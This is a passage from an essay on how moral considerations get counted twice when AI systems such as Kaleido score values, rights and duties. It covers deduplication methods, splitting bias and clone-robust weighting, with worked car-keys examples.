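Adding these two conditions gives the contradiction $0 > 0$. Counting a total of exactly zero as enough solves the problem in the grandmother case but creates the same contradiction in the witness case.

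Part of the difficulty comes from scoring an absent reason as an opposing one. The lack of a good film is not a reason against crossing a bridge. If absent reasons score zero, the traveller needs both the film and the meal to justify a toll of 25, but either would justify a toll of 10. Adding scores can therefore handle both cases where two reasons are needed and cases where one is enough. Keeling considers this change and rejects it. It does have a clear limit, because a sum can require two reasons only when something counts against the action. Otherwise, any one positive reason is enough.

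Keeling also anticipates the reply that his examples involve derivative reasons, and that only ultimate reasons have to add. There is no agreed list of ultimate reasons, so a defender of addition can use this reply against almost any counterexample. The same problem affects anyone who dismisses an item on a moral list as "merely derivative". They need to name the reason it derives from and explain how it depends on that reason.

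Even reasons from separate sources may not add up like numbers. Cullity describes a diner who has more reason to go to one restaurant than to another, but can't rank either against a concert. He concludes that a new reason from a new source strengthens the case for an act, but there may be no exact figure for how much. So showing that a right adds something to a value doesn't show that it adds its full score.

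### A value, its right and its duty

The father's right and his daughter's duty are the easier pair to judge, and they should count only once. In the 1910s, the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld argued that one person's claim against another and the other person's matching duty are the same relation, described from each person's side. The father has a claim against his daughter that she leave his keys alone if and only if she owes him a duty to leave them alone. Because neither can exist without the other, no comparison of cases could show that one has weight the other lacks.

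This applies only when the right and the duty match. The word "right" can also refer to a liberty, which is the absence of a duty. The father is at liberty to stay up all night, but that alone gives his daughter no duty to help him. A duty can also have its own source. If she once promised never to touch his keys, hiding them would break that promise as well as infringe his general right, so the promise should be scored separately. A vague label like "duty to respect his choices" could refer to the matching duty, the promise or both.

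The relation between the right and the value of autonomy is more controversial. On the interest theory of rights, which Joseph Raz developed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a person has a right when one of their interests is a sufficient reason to hold others to a duty. The father's interest in running his own life would then ground his right, and his right would ground his daughter's duty. As in the hospital case, the items all get their weight from one interest, so they should count once, and the verdict favours hiding the keys.

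But a theory of where rights come from does not determine how much they weigh. Raz himself thought a right could matter more than its holder's own interest. A journalist's right to protect sources, for example, is important largely because the public needs the news. Similarly, older people in general may benefit from being able to trust their relatives not to take their belongings. The right would then have one source in common with the father's autonomy and a second in this wider interest. It is clearest to drop the right and list the wider interest separately, just as one would list your enjoyment of the doughnuts separately from your mother's.

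Other philosophers think violating a right wrongs its holder, and that this wrong matters in addition to the loss of whatever the right protects. Suppose the father's car has broken down and his daughter refuses to lend him hers. He misses the same journeys as he would if she hid his keys, but she hasn't violated his rights. Someone who thinks hiding the keys is worse gives weight to something other than the missed journeys.

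A stronger example is killing one innocent person to save two strangers, which most people think would be wrong. If the victim's right to life only restated the value of a life, two lives would outweigh one and the killing would be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show a right outweighing good consequences, and adds that saving a billion people would presumably outweigh the right. So a right can add weight without being absolute.

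A defender of the single weight can reply that autonomy means having the final say over one's own affairs, not the number of journeys one can make. The daughter overrides her father's decision when she hides his keys but not when she refuses a loan. On this understanding, the autonomy item already includes the wrong of overriding him, and listing his right separately counts that wrong twice. Whether the right adds anything therefore depends partly on what the person or system scoring "autonomy" took the word to mean. The right may add something if the word meant only the freedom to drive, but probably doesn't if it also covered being overruled.

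Consent can help to separate the two objections. Suppose that last year the father asked his daughter to take his keys if his doctor ever told him to stop driving. She no longer wrongs him by taking them, but he still loses the freedom to drive. His consent removes only one objection, just as the mother's phone call removed only her half of the case for doughnuts. The test isn't conclusive, because giving consent is a way of exercising autonomy, so it could also weaken the objection based on autonomy.

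A right or duty might also affect the verdict without adding weight of its own. Many philosophers think that some facts only strengthen or weaken other reasons. For example, the fact that a child is yours may strengthen your reason to save her. If the father's right works like this, it should raise the score for autonomy and not get a separate score. Raz also argued that there are exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. The daughter's duty might mean that her own convenience should not count in favour of hiding the keys, however great it is. A negative score for the duty would not represent this, since a great enough convenience could still outweigh it. Critics doubt that exclusionary reasons exist, partly because such reasons can require people to act against the balance of reasons.

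In the car keys case, the matching duty adds no weight to the right, so the verdict depends on how much of the right's weight is not already counted elsewhere. As calculated earlier, that share would have to exceed 60% to reverse the verdict. Under the simplest form of the interest theory, it is zero. Under the view that violating a right is a further wrong, it is above zero but not necessarily above 60%.

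### Questions for a pair of items

Four questions help to decide whether two items carry separate weight.

1. **Do they describe the same fact?** If the only difference is the wording, one of them is a restatement. Different facts can still share a weight, as the wife's labour and her need for transport do, and one fact can carry two weights.
2. **Do they concern the same person?** Harms to Bill and to Bob are separate even if the descriptions are identical. Two items about Bill could still be separate, since he can catch two diseases.
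3. **Does their weight come from the same source?** Put the decision analysts' "Why do you care about that?" to each item, and check whether both chains of answers end at the same instance of value. If they share only part of their source, replace them with one entry for each end point.
4. **Would each still count if the other were absent?** If one would lose all its force, it is derivative. If both would still count, also ask whether the second adds anything once the first is in place. Either of Bill's vaccines would matter without the other, but he needs only one.

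The table applies the questions to some of the pairs above, and to one new pair.

| Pair | Same fact? | Same person? | Same source? | Does each count alone? | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film and the meal | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Two vaccines for Bill's one disease | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| The father's safety and a pedestrian's safety | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| The father's claim and his daughter's matching duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, neither exists alone | 1 |
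| The father's autonomy and his right to self-determination | Disputed | Yes | At least partly | Disputed | 1, or 1 and a fraction |

The fourth question is the easiest to misuse. Answering it requires imagining a case in which the father's right is at stake but his autonomy is not, because deleting the word "autonomy" from the list doesn't remove his autonomy from the original case. Suppose his daughter borrows his car overnight without asking and returns it before he wakes. If that still wrongs him, the right has some weight of its own, though perhaps much less than it has when she hides his keys.

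## Removing duplicates before adding

When two items together deserve only the weight of one, the simplest remedy is to remove one before adding the scores, which leaves the formula unchanged. But a program has to find the pairs first, and wording is a poor guide. "Autonomy" and "self-determination" mean much the same thing but share no words, while "the driver's right to safety" and "the pedestrian's right to safety" are separate considerations that differ by a single word.

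### Kaleido's filter

Kaleido already removes some duplicates. Sorensen and colleagues describe the procedure in enough detail to show which ones get through:

1. Kaleido generates 100 candidate considerations, the ones it rates most probable for the action.
2. It scores each candidate's relevance and sorts the candidates from most to least relevant.
3. It takes them in that order and rejects any with a relevance score below a threshold.
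4. It compares each remaining candidate with the items of the same type that it has already accepted. It measures how many words they share and how similar their embeddings are.
5. It accepts the candidate if both measures stay below their limits for every one of those items.

Embeddings are the lists of numbers that Zhu and Lazar also used to compare the meaning of criteria. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ measures how closely they point in the same direction:

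$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

Kaleido accepts a candidate $v$ of type $t$ (value, right or duty) if it meets three conditions:

$$R(v \mid a) \ge T_t, \qquad \max_{u \in L_t} w(u, v) < N, \qquad \max_{u \in L_t} \cos(u, v) < S_t$$

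Here $w$ is the word overlap, $T_t$, $N$ and $S_t$ are the thresholds, and $L_t$ is the set of accepted items of type $t$. Because $L_t$ holds only items of the candidate's own type, stricter thresholds would not remove repeats across types. Even if only one item of each type remained, the list could still contain safety, a right to safety and a duty to ensure safety.

The way Sorensen and colleagues chose the filter's thresholds gave them no reason to remove restatements under different headings. They searched for the settings that made Kaleido's lists overlap most, word for word, with GPT-4's lists for the same situations. GPT-4's lists contain such restatements, so a filter that removed them would often have scored worse.

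To measure the filter's effect, they asked people to compare lists from the 3-billion-parameter version of Kaleido, with and without the filter, against GPT-4's lists. The table shows how often the raters preferred Kaleido's.

| Version | Overall (%) | Coverage (%) | Accuracy (%) | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the similarity filter | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 8.2 |
| Without it | 50.0 | 60.5 | 52.9 | 8.2 |

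The difference probably arose because repeats took up places that other considerations could have filled. Length does not explain it, since the lists were equally long on average. The evidence is fairly weak, though. Two people rated each of 200 situations, and they agreed on the overall preference only 57% of the time. With 400 ratings per version, chance typically moves a win rate by about 2.5 points.

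These figures also measure how appealing raters found a list, so they don't show whether a verdict was accurate. "Accuracy" in the table is the raters' opinion of the items. The raters did not see which items supported the action and which opposed it, so they could not have noticed that repetition favoured one side.

### Ways to compare two items

A developer who wants to catch more repeats has several methods to choose from, each with its own typical errors.

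| Method | Input | Merges when | Typical false merge | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity across all types | Two labels or explanations | Similarity exceeds a limit | A driver's and a pedestrian's right to safety | Autonomy and a right to self-determination |
| Two-way entailment | Two full sentences | Each implies the other | Two sentences that leave out whose interest is at stake | "It causes pain" and "it causes severe pain" |
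| Clustering | The matches or similarities among all items | Items link up into a group | Two concerns that both resemble a vaguer item | A repeat just outside the group |
| Language model | Two or more items and a definition of "same" | The model judges them the same | A right that adds something to its value | A restatement that sounds like a new angle |

#### Text similarity

The smallest change to Kaleido would be to compare every candidate with every accepted item, regardless of type. This is not enough, as comparing labels by word overlap alone shows. A common measure of overlap is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both labels.

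| Pair | Word overlap | Same concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for others' property; duty to respect others' property | 0.67 | Yes |
| Right to property; right to privacy | 0.67 | No |
| Driver's right to safety; pedestrian's right to safety | 0.75 | No |
| Autonomy; right to self-determination | 0 | At least partly |

Any similarity threshold low enough to merge the first pair also merges the second and third. Deleting "right to" and "duty to" before the comparison separates property from privacy, but it does not help match autonomy with self-determination.

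Embeddings can connect those two because they don't depend on shared words, but they are still sensitive to wording. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences that differed only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. A system that compares explanations this way could therefore treat "hiding the keys protects the father" and "hiding the keys does not protect the father" as duplicates, even though they belong on opposite sides of the sum.

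*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) traces much of this problem to shared words. A sentence that reverses the original's meaning usually keeps most of its words, while a faithful restatement replaces them. In natural examples, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and restatements about 6%. The embeddings placed the reversal closer to the original than the restatement in all 180 comparisons. When the experiment controlled for shared words, the reversal was farther away in 29 of 36 comparisons. This suggests that embeddings do capture the difference in meaning, but shared words can still make a contradiction look more similar to the original than a restatement does.

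Language models can also confuse who is affected. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) compared the internal representations of four older language models with human judgments. People rated sentences as more similar when the same person did the same thing to the same person, but the models' representations were more similar when the grammar matched, even if the roles had changed.

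Merging two people's interests can reverse a verdict, just as double counting can. Suppose safety scores +0.9 in the car-keys case (+0.5 for the father and +0.4 for pedestrians) and autonomy scores -0.6, for a total of +0.3. If a filter deletes the pedestrians' safety as a repeat of the father's, the total falls to -0.1 and the verdict turns against hiding the keys, even though the pedestrians' safety is a separate reason to hide them.

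#### Two-way entailment

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) uses entailment to group a language model's answers to factual questions. One answer entails another if it implies it, and two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. A smaller model reads both answers together with the question and labels the relation in each direction as entailment, neutral or contradiction. It needs the question because "Paris" implies "the capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" When checked against 300 hand-labelled answers, the method was 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% accurate on another.

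A moral label such as "autonomy" makes no claim, so it can't imply anything. A system would have to compare sentences instead, such as "hiding the keys overrides the father's decision to drive". Kaleido's explanations could supply these sentences.

But longer texts rarely imply each other exactly. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tried two-way entailment on free-form plans, but it separated similar plans so often that the results were unhelpful. Requiring entailment in only one direction, with no contradiction, had the same problem.

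Entailment also doesn't establish whether two sentences describe the same consideration. "It would cause severe pain" implies "it would cause pain", but not the reverse, so the two-way rule keeps both even though they describe the same pain. A one-way rule would catch that duplicate. Two sentences can also imply each other but concern different people if neither identifies them, as when "someone could be injured" refers once to the father and once to a pedestrian.

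#### Asking a language model

A language model can apply the tests that similarity scores leave out, including the questions about persons and sources in the previous section. The result depends on how the prompt defines a duplicate.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring records with a language model, tells the model to group criteria that are "synonymous or overlapping" and to put each criterion in exactly one group. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for building rubrics, first clusters criteria by their embeddings and then prompts a model to identify those that are "essentially duplicates", with the instruction "When in doubt, keep rubrics separate". In the car-keys case, a model following the broader instruction would probably merge the right to self-determination into autonomy and lose anything that right adds. Under the narrower instruction, it might keep both, and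 the part they share would be counted twice.

The closest moral example is *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which collected values from 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed each person about how ChatGPT should handle a morally difficult request, then wrote a short card describing what the person thought deserved attention. Another step found existing cards with similar embeddings and asked a language model whether any expressed the same value. Two cards could merge only if they met all four conditions:

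- Someone following one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other.
- A person who had expressed one value would feel that the other card fully captured it.
- The cards had roughly the same level of detail.
- The people behind the cards would regard any difference as an oversight and agree to correct it.

The process ended with 85 values, and 95% of participants felt that their merged value represented them well. This is good evidence that the procedure rarely merged values that people wanted to keep apart. It does not show how many duplicates remained, because participants judged only the card they received, not the full list. The safeguard also relied on people who could object, and an automatic verdict system has none.

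Another option is to show the judge the whole list instead of one pair at a time. For *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (2026), annotators read lists of arguments about public debates and picked the smallest subset that kept every distinct idea. They found substantial redundancy in a standard dataset's reference lists, whereas about 95% of the points in a language model's lists were distinct. The same instruction would suit a moral list because it makes the annotator look at all the headings together.

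#### How the methods compare

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested three of these approaches on the same answers. GPT-4o-mini gave 100 short answers to each of 131 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a continent, and a person grouped the answers by meaning. The table shows how often each approach agreed with that person about whether two answers meant the same thing, for questions whose answers fell into more than one group.

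| Method | Agreement with the human grouping (%) |
|---|---|
| Entailment judged by a language model | 84 |
| Entailment judged by a smaller classifier | 85 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.05 | 82 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.10 | 79 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.15 | 66 |

The threshold mattered more than the method. A developer would therefore need hand-labelled moral pairs to set the threshold, and might need different thresholds for short labels and full explanations. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, but moral pairs are also harder to judge than continents, because people can fully understand both items and still disagree about whether they share a weight.

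All these methods are limited because they either keep an item whole or remove it. In the notation used earlier, deduplication sets $s$, the share of the two extra autonomy items that is new, to 0 or 1. Suppose the true share is 0.4. The correct total is then 0.3 - 0.9 × 0.4 = -0.06. A judge who merges items that are more than half repetition would delete both and get +0.3, which gives the wrong verdict. Merging items that are "mostly the same" works only if the verdict changes at $s$ = 1/2, and here it changes at $s$ = 1/3.

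### Groups and chains

Pairwise decisions about which considerations match still have to be turned into groups. Suppose a list contains the father's safety, road safety, and pedestrians' safety. The father's safety is similar to road safety, and road safety is similar to pedestrians' safety, but the father and the pedestrians are different people. A program that merges everything connected by a chain of matches will put all three in one group.

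Exact sameness cannot produce such a chain. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Similarity offers no such guarantee, because small differences add up. If two neighbouring pairs each have a cosine similarity of $c$, the similarity between the two ends can be as low as

$$2c^2 - 1$$

At a threshold of 0.8, the similarity between the two ends can be as low as 0.28. At 0.70, the threshold Zhu and Lazar used to compare human and model lists, it can be as low as -0.02, so the two ends can be unrelated.

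Broad labels cause the same problem even without embeddings. Sorensen and colleagues checked whether ValuePrism contained 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For each right, an entailment model found the 20 closest entries, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They matched both the presumption of innocence and the right to an effective remedy to one entry, "the right to due process". Both matches are reasonable, but a person can be presumed innocent and still have no remedy when a court treats them unfairly.

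Some clustering methods allow these chains. *HEDGE* (2025) joins answers into one group whenever a path of matches connects them, and checks for contradictions to keep opposites apart. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a claim joins a group if it matches any one member, and a later step breaks up the larger groups. Chains are also an old problem in matching database records. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) cites a warning from that field that one false match can spread through a whole group, and describes a repair that adds and deletes links until every group is consistent.

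For a list of eight considerations, a simpler rule is to merge a group only if every pair in it matches. Checking every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if entailment must hold in both directions, compared with 4,950 and 9,900 for Kaleido's original 100 candidates. *TransClean* (2025) treats missing matches as signs of possible error. If a chain of matches puts A and C in one group but the matching model rejects the pair when it compares them directly, at least one match in the chain is worth rechecking.

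Kaleido's filter does not build groups, but the order of the candidates can decide which ones it keeps. If road safety has the highest relevance score, it enters first and could block both the father's safety and pedestrians' safety. If the father's safety enters first, it blocks road safety, and pedestrians' safety is then kept. The sum has one safety item in the first case and two in the second, although the relevance scores might differ by only 0.01.

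### Which score a merged item should keep

If a program correctly merges the three autonomy items, which contributed -0.6, -0.5 and -0.4, it needs a single score for the merged item. Several rules for choosing that score seem reasonable. The comparison below uses a relevance of 0.75 and a valence of -0.8 for autonomy, as before, 1.0 and -0.5 for the right, and 0.8 and -0.5 for the duty. The last two columns add the merged score to the original safety score of +0.9 and to a weaker one of +0.55.

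| Rule | Merged contribution | Total, safety +0.9 | Total, safety +0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the item with the strongest contribution | -0.6 | +0.3 | -0.05 |
| Keep the item with the highest relevance | -0.5 | +0.4 | +0.05 |
| Average the contributions | -0.5 | +0.4 | +0.05 |
| Combine the highest relevance with the strongest valence | -0.8 | +0.1 | -0.25 |

When safety is weaker, the verdict depends on which rule is used. Combining the highest relevance with the strongest valence is the worst option, because it produces an item stronger than any of the three it replaces.

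Keeping the strongest contribution makes sense when one item contains the others, as "at least two years of life" contains "at least one year". But when the items are only different wordings of one concern, the differences between their scores are mostly noise, and the strongest score tends to be too strong. With independent, normally distributed errors, the largest of three scores is on average about 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the largest of five about 1.16. Restating a concern would therefore still inflate its score, though much less than adding the scores would. Averaging the scores of true restatements avoids this bias.

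Kaleido processes candidates from most to least relevant, so it keeps the most relevant item among duplicates. This would be risky if the filter compared items across types. In the honking list, safety and the right to safety had opposite labels, so the filter would keep whichever had the slightly higher relevance score, and that item's label would decide which side safety was on. Opposite labels are a reason to stop the merge and check whether the items concern different people or one of the labels is wrong.

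The cleanest solution is to write one description of the merged concern and give it a new score. The daughter's system could replace the three items with "the father's say over whether he drives", then score its relevance and direction once. This requires an extra call to the model, and the new description has to cover everything the old ones did. The user then has a single line to inspect, reweight or remove.

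### The case for leaving repeats in

The argument for keeping similar items comes from *Many Voices, One Reward*, which scores AI answers with rubrics written from five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. Each role writes its own criteria and gives each one a weight from 1 to 3. The method deletes a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one, and the earlier one keeps its weight.

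One reason not to merge overlapping criteria is that agreement between roles may be a sign of importance. The other is that a model can introduce its own bias when classifying criteria as redundant.

In one experiment, when a language model merged the criteria, the rubrics became less accurate at picking the better of two or more answers. Accuracy fell by 5 to 13 points across three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two benchmarks. This is a good reason to distrust that particular merging prompt, but it doesn't show that removing repeats caused the drop. The prompt also told the model to delete both criteria whenever two contradicted each other, and to aim for a list of no more than 20. Five roles typically produced between 15 and 35 criteria, so on longer lists the model may have had to delete distinct points to reach the target.

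The argument from agreement also depends on the roles being independent, but one model plays all five. The model gets the same question and sample answer in each role, and any of its blind spots or habits can affect all five judgments. A plain sum counts these as five independent judgments. By the formula given earlier for correlated estimates, they are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judgments if their correlation is 0.6, and to only 2.8 if it is 0.2.

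Language models tend to repeat themselves across separate attempts. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same public debates, and found that separately generated model essays kept returning to the same arguments, while people used a wider range. If a model would mention autonomy in almost any answer about an elderly parent, five mentions from five roles reflect the model's habits more than the importance of autonomy.

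Pooling drafts from different roles helped more than pooling repeated drafts from one prompt. With the smallest Qwen2.5 model, rubrics from a single draft were right 40.3% of the time on one benchmark and 40.9% on the other. Pooling five drafts from the same general prompt raised this to 43.9% and 45.1%, and pooling the five roles raised it to 51.2% and 55.1%. *Many Voices, One Reward* attributes the gain from roles to the different criteria they contribute. This supports asking for several perspectives, but it is not evidence that a point deserves extra weight when several of them raise it.

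Other rubric studies suggest that more coverage helps even when it brings repetition. *Rubricon* pooled five drafts without removing duplicates, and the correlation with human rubrics rose from 0.364 for the best single draft to 0.402. A version that added missing criteria and pruned others reached 0.428 with about 32 criteria per task, compared with 103 in the pooled list, so most of the extra criteria were unnecessary.

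*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) illustrates the harm of leaving duplicates in with two answers to a question about longer opening hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, and the other makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria. When the criteria have equal weights, the less informative answer wins because it gets credit three times for one property, although agreement among the criteria doesn't show that the property is important in this case.

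Agreement between different models would be better evidence than agreement between roles, although models trained on similar data also share errors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, collect criteria from several leading models and then use a language model to merge the redundant ones. Adding both steps to their pipeline at once raised the score of a model trained on the rubrics from 63.8 to 65.0 on a medical benchmark. The gain can't be credited to either step alone, but it shows that merging need not be harmful.

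A program can merge duplicate items and still record how many roles or models raised each point. People can then check whether that number predicts how important they think the point is. A fair test would compare three versions of the same list: one with the repeats left in, one with them merged, and one merged with extra weight for points that several roles raised. It would set no length limit and delete no contradictions. It would also need a control in which one role writes five drafts. If agreement between roles predicts importance no better than agreement between those drafts, the agreement between roles only measures how often the model repeats itself.

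## Dividing weight among overlapping considerations

A developer can also keep every item on the list and limit how much the overlapping ones count together. The simplest method is a group budget, a fixed total weight that the items in a group share. If the three autonomy items in the car-keys case share a budget of 1 equally, each counts at a third of its original strength:

$$0.9 - \tfrac{1}{3}(0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) = +0.4$$

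The group now contributes -0.5 instead of -1.5, and the verdict favours hiding the keys. Merging the three items and averaging their scores gives the same total, but with a budget the user can still see and question each item.

A budget can also represent partial overlap, which deduplication cannot. If the budget is $B$, the total is $0.9 - 0.5B$, so the verdict reverses only if the three items are worth more than 1.8 separate considerations. Someone who thinks they are worth about 1.3 gets a total of +0.25.

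Equal shares pass the clone test fairly well. Adding an exact copy of the autonomy item moves the group's contribution from -0.5 to -0.525, a change equal to 4% of the copied item's own contribution. But a budget still has one fault of averaging, though only within the group. Adding a weak item that contributes -0.1 shrinks the group's contribution to -0.4 and raises the total to +0.5.

Switches for single items work badly too. If a user sets autonomy to zero and its share moves to the other two items, the group still contributes -0.45. If its share doesn't move, the group contributes -0.3. The switch should apply to the whole group.

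Someone also has to decide how to group the considerations. If every group gets a budget of 1, a developer who puts the father's safety and the pedestrians' safety in separate groups gives safety twice as much weight as a developer who puts them in one group. Separating them may well be right, since different people are at risk, but the weight on safety now depends on the number of groups, as it depended before on the number of items. Setting each budget by judgment does not solve this, because people's judgments also depend on how finely the list divides a concern.

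### Splitting bias

People tend to give a criterion more total weight once it has been divided into parts, a tendency decision analysts call splitting bias. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight criteria in value trees, which place broad objectives at the top and more specific criteria below them. Each tree had three objectives, which branched into three, four, five or six criteria. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree.

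The bias appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat smaller when the experimenters derived the weights from people's overall judgments than when people weighted the criteria one by one. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out a criterion makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

*On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) offers a more mechanical explanation. People's numbers mostly express a ranking, and the analyst then rescales them to add up to 1. Someone who ranks safety above autonomy might give them 2 points and 1 point, so that autonomy gets a third of the weight. If the list splits autonomy into three parts, the same person might give safety 4 points and the parts 3, 2 and 1. Autonomy now has 6 of the 10 points, although the person's opinion of it hasn't changed.

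When weights come from ranks, splitting a criterion can also lower its total weight. If three criteria are scored 3, 2 and 1, the top one gets half the weight. If it is split into two parts that each seem less important than the other criteria, the others might score 4 and 3 and the parts 2 and 1, which gives the parts a combined share of only 30%. In an experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) found that dividing a criterion could raise or lower its weight.

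The early evidence also has a statistical problem. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that it came from averages over large groups, which tend towards equal weights. If people answered at random, each item on a four-item list would average 25%, so three autonomy items would total 75%, compared with 50% for one autonomy item on a two-item list. The averages would show a large splitting bias even though nobody had a consistent opinion to distort. The later experiment partly answers this worry, because it found that individuals' weights changed with the structure of the tree.

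A related effect occurs in choices between gambles, when the description of a gamble divides one possible event into two. In a preregistered online experiment with real payments, Guhling and Römeis (2026, *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*) found that a first split raised the share of people choosing the option it favoured by about 19.5 percentage points, and that further splits added less. This is only an analogy, since chance events are not moral considerations, but it suggests that restating a consideration even once could greatly change how people weight a list.

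#### Proposed corrections

One remedy is hierarchical weighting, in which people first weight the broad objectives and then divide each objective's weight among its criteria. In an example from Pöyhönen, two objectives have weights of 0.70 and 0.30. The first has three criteria with local weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so their final weights are 0.35, 0.21 and 0.14. However many criteria the first objective has, they share 0.70, so its weight acts as a group budget. This works only if the detail in the criteria does not influence the weights people give the objectives.

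*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) proposes to estimate the bias and correct for it. Its model assumes that people start from equal weights and then adjust them too little. In a simplified version,

$$w_{\text{stated}} = \lambda\, w_{\text{true}} + (1 - \lambda)\, w_{\text{equal}}$$

where $w_{\text{equal}}$ is the concern's share under equal weights and $\lambda$ measures how far the person adjusts. Suppose someone gives autonomy 0.45 when it is one of two items, and 0.575 when it makes up three of four. The equal shares are 0.5 and 0.75, so the stated weight rose by 0.125 when the equal share rose by 0.25. That makes $\lambda$ equal to 0.5, and solving either equation gives a true weight of 0.40. The method requires asking the same person at least twice, with differently divided lists.

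Showing people what their answers imply may also help. Pöyhönen recommends combining weighting methods and letting people examine the results as they go. One experiment in the thesis found that greater awareness of the methodology reduced the biases. Still, *Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (2015) lists the tendency towards equal weights as a bias that is difficult to correct.

These experiments tested people, and a language model may assign weights differently. A developer can check by asking the model to weight a list with one autonomy item and then the same list with three.

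### Clone-proof weighting

Group budgets treat membership as all or nothing, whereas clone-proof weighting uses the distances between items, so that close items share much of their weight and distant ones share none. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) developed this method in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* for AI benchmarks, where several similar tasks can unfairly favour the models that are good at them. The user supplies a distance between every pair of items, and a rule turns the distances into positive weights that add up to 1.

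Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extend the method from ordinary geometric space to any consistent measure of distance. They require five properties, or axioms:

- Positivity: every item has a weight above zero.
- Symmetry: if exchanging some items leaves all the distances unchanged, those items have equal weights.
- Clone fairness: the difference between two items' weights is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.
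- Continuity: moving the items slightly changes their weights only slightly.
- Locality: adding near-copies of an item barely changes the weights of items at least a distance $\alpha$ away from it.

The axioms allow the total weight of a group of near-copies to differ a little from that of the item they copy, because Berriaud and Wattenhofer showed that requiring the two to be equal conflicts with fairness. Suppose safety is far from three autonomy items (a value, a right and a duty) that lie close together. Under the equal-total rule, the three share half the weight, so they get 1/6 each if they are equally spaced. If the right and the duty are much closer to each other than to the value, the rule treats that pair as one item, which leaves 1/4 for the value and 1/8 each for the right and the duty. This holds however close together the three are, so one item could get twice the weight of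 another that is nearly identical to it.

#### A small construction

Berriaud and colleagues give a simple rule that satisfies all five axioms:

1. Choose a cut-off between 0 and $\alpha$, and link every two items whose distance is no greater than the cut-off.
2. Put two items in the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other items.
3. Give every class the same total weight, and divide it equally within the class.
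4. Repeat this for every cut-off, and average the results.

Suppose the three autonomy items are 0.2 apart, safety is at distance 1 from each of them, and $\alpha$ is 1. For cut-offs below 0.2 there are four classes, so the autonomy items have 3/4 of the weight. For cut-offs between 0.2 and 1 there are two classes, and they have 1/2. Averaged evenly over the cut-offs, their share is

$$0.2 \times \tfrac{3}{4} + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.55$$

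and safety has 0.45. The verdict score is 0.45 × 0.9 - 0.55 × 0.5 = +0.13, compared with -0.15 when all four items have equal weights.

With $k$ autonomy items instead of three, the fraction 3/4 becomes $k/(k+1)$. Their combined share rises as $k$ grows but never passes 0.6. If each new item had a score of -0.5, the total would stay above +0.06 no matter how many were added. In a plain sum, two such items would outweigh safety.

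#### What near-copies can gain

Berriaud and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. For the rule above, with the cut-offs averaged evenly, let $n$ be the number of items before anyone adds copies. Let $N$ be the weight that the copied item and its neighbours within $\alpha$ had at that point, and let every copy lie within a distance $\rho$ of the original. The original and its copies together then have a weight of at most

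$$N + \frac{2n^2\rho}{\alpha}$$

The bound does not depend on the number of copies, so adding more cannot push the weight past it. But the bound is loose. For a list that starts with one safety item and one autonomy item, with copies added within 0.02 of the autonomy item, it is 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66, although the true share cannot exceed 0.51 if the autonomy items are all 0.02 apart. For an eight-item list, the second term passes 1 once $\rho/\alpha$ exceeds 1/128, and the bound then rules out nothing. It is probably of little use for paraphrases on a list of ordinary length.

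In a simulation, Berriaud and colleagues took a made-up news feed of 26 posts and added 20 close variants of one of them. With equal weights, the variants and the original post together had almost half the total weight. With clone-proof weights, they had about as much as a few independent posts. The rule also reduced the weight of six similar posts from independent users, which was unavoidable because the distances contained no information about who had copied whom.

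Moral lists have the same difficulty. If distance is based on wording, a driver's right to safety and a pedestrian's could share the weight of one concern, while autonomy and self-determination each get full weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the user, so the axioms protect only against what counts as a copy under that distance. The axioms also don't cover how much each item matters, which someone has to score separately.

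### Whitening

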